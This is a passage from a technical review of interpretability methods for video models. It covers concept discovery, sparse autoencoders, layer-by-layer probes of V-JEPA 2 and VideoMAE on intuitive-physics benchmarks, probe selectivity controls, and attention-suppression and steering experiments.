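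Such a picture can show a combination that the static and dynamic measure has no label for, such as a certain object moving in a certain way. But it doesn't show how much of a layer behaves like that, and Kowal warns that people easily see what they expect in these images.

Concept discovery looks for recurring patterns in the features of real videos. Kowal's dissertation describes a version for video transformers.

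1. Group neighbouring features within each video into tubelets, regions that extend through space and time.
2. Average the features in each tubelet, then group similar tubelets from different videos. Each group is a candidate concept.
3. Remove a random half of all the concepts, record how much the network's performance falls, and repeat this thousands of times. Concepts whose removal tends to go with large falls rank as important.

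The method keeps the location information that averaging over a clip discards, and it tests whether a network uses information as well as whether the network contains it. Across transformers trained for different tasks, early layers mostly encoded position, middle layers encoded objects, and deeper layers encoded objects together with how they changed over time. In one action recognition network, the important concepts included objects being dropped and the containers they fell into. Kowal also used the rankings to remove unhelpful parts of a network, which raised its accuracy by 4.3% and cut its computation by a third.

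Sparse autoencoders address the problem of concepts spread across units. They convert a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and learn to reconstruct the original activations from it. Ideally, each entry then stands for one concept, even if the network had spread that concept over hundreds of units. Kowal describes their wide use on image models, including one autoencoder trained jointly on several networks to find the concepts those networks share. Sparse autoencoders are easier to train on billions of examples than older grouping methods, but he considers it unclear whether they find better concepts.

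With all of these methods, a person still has to decide what a discovered pattern means, including whether it reflects static or dynamic information. A concept that appears whenever something is dropped might respond to the fall itself or to an object in mid-air, which a single frame can show. Shuffling the frames and checking whether the concept still appears would help distinguish the two.

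## What do layer-by-layer probes find, and do they escape the same limits?

A diagnostic task can reveal more about a network if researchers score it at every layer instead of only at the output. To do this, they train a separate probe on the activations of each layer of a frozen network, then plot the probes' accuracy against depth. Han and colleagues used this method to find the depth at which the direction of time stopped being easy to read from one encoder's activations. Other studies in 2026 applied the method to motion and physical events.

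### Three kinds of probe

A probe's result depends on what the probe can compute. The large version of V-JEPA 2 divides a 16-frame clip into 1,568 blocks, 196 for each of eight time steps, and every layer represents each block with 1,024 numbers.

A linear probe usually averages these descriptions over all N blocks, f = (1/N) Σ hᵢ, and then computes a weighted sum, Wf + b.

A multi-layer probe also starts from the average but adds at least one hidden layer, W₂·g(W₁f), where g is a fixed nonlinear function. It can therefore separate cases that no straight line can. For example, it can detect from the first layer of Network B whether the light changed.

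An attentive probe learns how much weight to give each block instead of averaging them, so it can pick out a ball from the background. If the probe also has a layer in which the blocks exchange information, it can compare the ball's position at different moments, but it is then doing part of the video analysis itself.

### A jump a third of the way through

Joseph and colleagues probed every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2, mainly with linear probes. One task was to tell possible from impossible videos in IntPhys. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% for the first third of the layers, then jumped to between 85 and 95%. It peaked in the middle third and fell towards the output. The jump occurred at the same relative depth in all three sizes and for permanence, shape and continuity. The researchers call this region the Physics Emergence Zone.

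To find out which aspects of motion become readable there, they simulated 392 videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Linear probes could read the speed from the earliest layers, but could read the direction reliably only from the jump onwards. In a similar set of 280 videos with accelerating balls, probes could also read the size of the acceleration from early layers.

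The jump marks a change in how the network stores the direction, not the depth at which it first acquires it. Probes on individual blocks found traces of the direction earlier, but these were tied to particular places in the picture. A probe trained on one half of the frame generalised poorly to the other half until the jump, after which probes could read the direction from single blocks anywhere in the frame.

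Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained a new V-JEPA predictor on each layer's features and gave it the surprise test, which uses prediction error to pick out the impossible video. Predictors trained on the middle layers did best, but the one trained on the first layer also did well, although a linear probe there was near chance. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the predictor itself learned what was missing. The first layer evidently held enough information for a larger readout to succeed.

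### How general is the jump?

Joseph and colleagues probed for four other abilities to check whether any task would show a jump at one third of the depth in these networks. Telling shuffled from normal videos showed the same jump, but counting objects, classifying ImageNet photographs and recognising the actions in Something-Something did not. They conclude that the jump is specific to tasks that require coherence over the whole clip.

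The Something-Something result is odd, given how badly I3D did on that dataset when the videos ran backwards. Joseph and colleagues say that frame-level information or short-range cues can in principle support the task. The dataset's 174 classes may also matter. Accuracy averaged over them depends on objects, hands and many types of movement, so a sudden gain in one of these might not show in the average.

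The jump also does not appear in every model. The smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 did not show it reliably. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, probed a small VideoMAE on IntPhys and found no jump, with 69.8% at the first layer and a peak of 70.1% at the sixth.

The rolling ball may also provide a shortcut. It starts within two metres of the centre along each axis and can travel more than four, so a fast ball tends to finish on the side it was heading for, and a late frame partly reveals its direction. A motion-direction task in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) had a similar shortcut, since the position at the first time step was enough to solve it. SigLIP, a still-image encoder, scored 97.4% on that task, and V-JEPA scored 98.8%. The gap was much wider when probing for the direction of time, where they scored 65.3% and 80.8% respectively. A single-frame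 control would show how much the ball's position helps.

### The best model depends on the probe

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, by Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, compares the three kinds of probe on six models, including LTX-Video, a diffusion model that generates video. The team probed each model at four depths and trained each probe three times.

On IntPhys 2, a group of four videos counts as correct only if both possible videos get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Four of the 24 ways to rank four videos satisfy this, so chance is 1/6, or about 16.7%. The other benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs, uses pairs of nearly identical videos with opposite answers to the same question. These encoders can't take a written question, so Punzo and colleagues kept the 4,943 pairs whose question amounts to "is this physically plausible?" and trained the probes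 to answer it directly. Guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

The table gives the average score at the best depth.

| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | Multi-layer | Attentive | Minimal Video Pairs, linear | Multi-layer | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 54.2% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 39.9% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 71.9% | 92.5% |
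| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0% | 47.7% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 66.4% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 45.1% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |

VideoMAE comes last on IntPhys 2 with a linear probe and first with an attentive one. LTX-Video does the reverse on Minimal Video Pairs. These rankings depend on the type of probe, so they don't give a single answer to which model contains more information about physics.

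Small differences on IntPhys 2 mean little, because the test set has only 51 groups of videos and the standard error is about seven points. VideoMAE's rise from 31.4% to 73.9% is far too large to be sampling error. The other benchmark has 989 test pairs, so its figures are much more precise.

The choice of probe may also explain an apparent disagreement about video generators. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) ran three of these models backwards, from a real video to the noise that would have produced it, and trained linear probes on the states along the way. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the generator WAN reached 81.3% and the large V-JEPA 2 reached 71.4%. LTX-Video, also a generator, looked weakest in the attentive columns above, but in the linear columns it is first on one benchmark and second on the other.

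Esmati and colleagues also averaged over all the layers of each network. If the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers perform near chance, as Joseph and colleagues found, they lower its average no matter how good the middle layers are.

They also report that probes of the generators' compressed input scored 50%, and conclude that the plausibility signal is absent there and arises inside the transformer. It would be safer to call the signal unreadable there than absent, since the transformer presumably computed it from that same input.

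### Do the probes need the order of the frames?

Punzo and colleagues ran benchmark controls on the probes. They kept the trained probes unchanged and gave the encoder either shuffled frames or one frame repeated. These are some of the results for attentive probes, from a single training run.

| Model and benchmark | Normal video | Shuffled | One frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, Minimal Video Pairs | 95.1% | 72.1% | 10.6% |
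| V-JEPA 2.1, Minimal Video Pairs | 94.9% | 81.2% | 15.5% |
| LTX-Video, Minimal Video Pairs | 84.2% | 35.0% | 9.8% |
| VideoMAE, IntPhys 2 | 76.5% | 52.9% | 17.6% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, IntPhys 2 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 15.7% |

One frame is clearly not enough. Scores on Minimal Video Pairs even fall below chance, presumably because two nearly identical videos often look the same in a single frame, so the model gives both the same answer.

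Shuffling the frames lowers scores much less, and V-JEPA 2.1's score on IntPhys 2 doesn't drop. Punzo and colleagues infer that some success there comes from cues that don't depend on order. This is plausible for many impossible events. If an object changes colour behind a screen, for example, the frames show both colours in any order. The encoder might also recover part of the original order from the frames' content. Either way, a high score from these probes is weak evidence that the encoder tracks how events unfold.

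### How much of the work does the probe do?

A more powerful probe scores higher either because it extracts information that a weaker probe can't, or because it has learned to solve the task from simpler features. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check which explanation is right for probes of language models.

The real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on the control task only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task.

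| Probe of the first layer of ELMo | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

ELMo is an early language model. The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a large hidden layer could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorising.

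The control also matters for comparing layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Probe accuracy can therefore peak at a layer for reasons other than the property under study.

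*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this remedy because the control task is trivial and unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a further argument from the same researchers, that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of how much information a layer holds. That is correct, but by the data processing inequality no layer can hold more information than the pixels, so this measure can't show what the network has made easier to use.

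*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a compromise, which is to measure the length of the shortest message that can convey the labels to someone who already has the features. This measure reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. Researchers still use control tasks, however, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the check on a probe.

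Control tasks are hard to apply to video because they need recurring inputs whose labels a probe can memorise. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of words, which recur, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Whole clips have the same problem because every test video is new.

Punzo and colleagues trained their attentive probes on randomised labels as a control. V-JEPA's score on Minimal Video Pairs fell from 95.1% to 10.1% of pairs, and to 50.6% of single videos. They take this as evidence that the probe's power alone does not explain its success. But the random labels follow no rule that could carry over to new videos, so any probe trained on them should classify about 50% of single videos correctly, even one powerful enough to learn by itself to recognise impossible events from the true labels. The result does make it unlikely that information leaked from the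 training videos to the test videos.

A more demanding test applies the same probe to an encoder whose training could not have taught it the property. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) did this with simulated fluids. Its main network, built on the same principle as V-JEPA, learned to predict how the fluid would develop. One comparison network was trained only on single frames, and another on invented dynamics that do not conserve the quantities a real fluid would. Probes read the fluid's physical properties from both at least as well as from the main network, so their success on the main network did not show that it had learned those properties from the physics. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the attentive probes used on video encoders.

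### What probes could not find

Even powerful probes sometimes fail. In *GTASA*, Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026) recorded scenes with several people in a video game whose engine supplies everyone's exact position in every frame. They then trained attentive probes on six frozen encoders for eleven tasks, but did not compare layers. The table shows five of the tasks for three of the encoders.

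| Task | Chance | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAE-v2 | DINOv2 (still images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone move? | 50% | 88.7% | 87.9% | 73.3% |
| Did a given person turn? | 50% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 58.6% |
| How far is a person from the camera? | 33.3% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| How far apart are two people? | 33.3% | 45.7% | 44.4% | 47.5% |
| Which of two people is closer to the camera? | 50% | 54.0% | 53.2% | 54.1% |

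The first two rows suggest that training on video helps an encoder represent movement. DINOv2 also provides a stricter baseline than chance. A probe can reach its 73.3% on the first task by comparing separately encoded frames or by using cues within them.

Cudlenco and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that frozen encoders barely represent how people are placed relative to each other. The three encoders taken from video language models did no better. But the probes could read one person's distance from the camera, and comparing two such distances would answer the last question. The probe may have struggled to learn which two people were meant, since it had only about 2,300 training clips. Similarly, one of Han and colleagues' probes failed to detect the direction of time, which a language model could still extract.

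### Readable does not mean used

Belinkov regards it as a main limitation of probing that a probe can read information the network doesn't use. The probe is trained separately from the network, and its training takes no account of what the network does with the information. The language-model studies he reviews have mixed results. In one, adjusting the activations to suit a probe for grammatical number made the model better at matching verbs to their subjects. In another, removing properties that probes could read well did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

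Joseph and colleagues tested whether the network uses what the probes find by interfering with attention, the mechanism through which blocks exchange information. At the jump, some of V-JEPA 2's attention heads begin to concentrate on blocks that are close in space and time. In those layers only, they set the attention between nearby blocks to zero, rescaled the rest, and probed again. The figures for direction are R², the share of the variation in the true values that the probe accounts for, where 1 means perfect predictions.

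| Suppressed attention | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 blocks away in space | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 steps away in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 blocks in space and 1 step in time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The combined condition makes direction almost impossible to read but hardly affects photograph recognition. This specific damage is good evidence that the network needs these connections to build the later features.

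Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that both tasks rely on one shared mechanism is less clear, because two partly separate mechanisms would also fit the table. Suppressing attention in time reduced performance on the physics task to chance but left direction at 0.83, while the combined condition harmed direction most. The suppression in time is also not very local. It removes every pairing of time steps no more than three steps apart, which is 44 of the 64 possible pairings among the eight steps. A condition that removed as many distant pairings would show whether nearness matters.

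The second test was steering, in which researchers change the activations to make the network represent something else. Joseph and colleagues trained a probe for the ball's direction, removed the feature it used from the activations, and trained another on the remainder, repeating this until probes could no longer read the direction. This required removing roughly 40 to 50 independent features at the jump. They then altered the activations so that balls rolling in all eight directions should appear to roll in one chosen direction. The average error was over 80 degrees when they used a single probe, about the same as without steering, but fell below 0.5 degrees when they used all the probes.

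Much of that precision comes from the method itself, which solves for activations that make the steering probes output the chosen angle. A separate probe trained on other videos is a fairer test. With 20 steering probes, its average error fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees, which supports the finding that direction is spread over many features.

This result still doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses these features, because it again comes from applying a probe to the altered activations. The model's predictor makes a direct test possible in principle. If the network uses these features, its forecast of the next frames from the altered activations should place the ball further along the new path.

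Alam's steering experiment shows this weakness even more clearly. A linear probe computes w·f + b, and Alam added α·w/‖w‖ to the activations f. This raises the probe's score by α‖w‖ whatever the video shows, so a large enough α must change the classification. Alam also found that the same change had no effect in later layers, and concluded that the physics representation sits in the earlier ones. But the probe read the sixth layer, and changes to later layers cannot affect it.

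Esmati and colleagues came closer to testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds. They added noise to one block of layers at a time while a generator was producing a video, then measured how implausible the finished video had become. Noise did the most harm in different blocks from those where plausibility was easiest to read. They too used a probe to judge the videos, but the noise could affect its score only by changing the model's output. Kowal and colleagues also tested effects on the output, by removing units from SlowFast and measuring its accuracy on its actual task.

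### Do probes escape the two criticisms?

Probing at least partly addresses the first criticism, that proxy tasks do not interpret the intermediate layers. A score taken only at the end of the network would not show the jump in V-JEPA 2 or the decline towards the output.

Freezing the network also addresses the second criticism, about training on a particular dataset, as it did in Hadji and Wildes's YUVL experiment. But these studies have not yet compared copies of one network trained on different videos. Punzo and colleagues compared models that differ in training data, training method and often size, so they describe the differences they found as associations. Belinkov had already noted that experiments comparing copies of one network trained on different data were scarce in language research.

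A probe is itself a proxy task, applied at an earlier point in the network. Someone has to choose the property in advance and find labelled examples of it. According to Alam, only 360 IntPhys videos have the balanced labels that a probe needs, and both Alam and Joseph et al. relied on them. The videos can also contain shortcuts, as the motion-direction task in *V-JEPA-LM* did. The conclusion still assumes that a system without the property would fail, and this now has to hold for the probe as well as the network.

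Comparisons between layers of one network are more reliable, because the videos, labels and probe design are the same at every layer. A shortcut can still become easier to decode with depth, just as word identity became harder to decode with depth in ELMo. Even so, a jump in probe accuracy from 50% to 90% between neighbouring layers shows that something relevant to the task changed there, so researchers know which layers to intervene on next.
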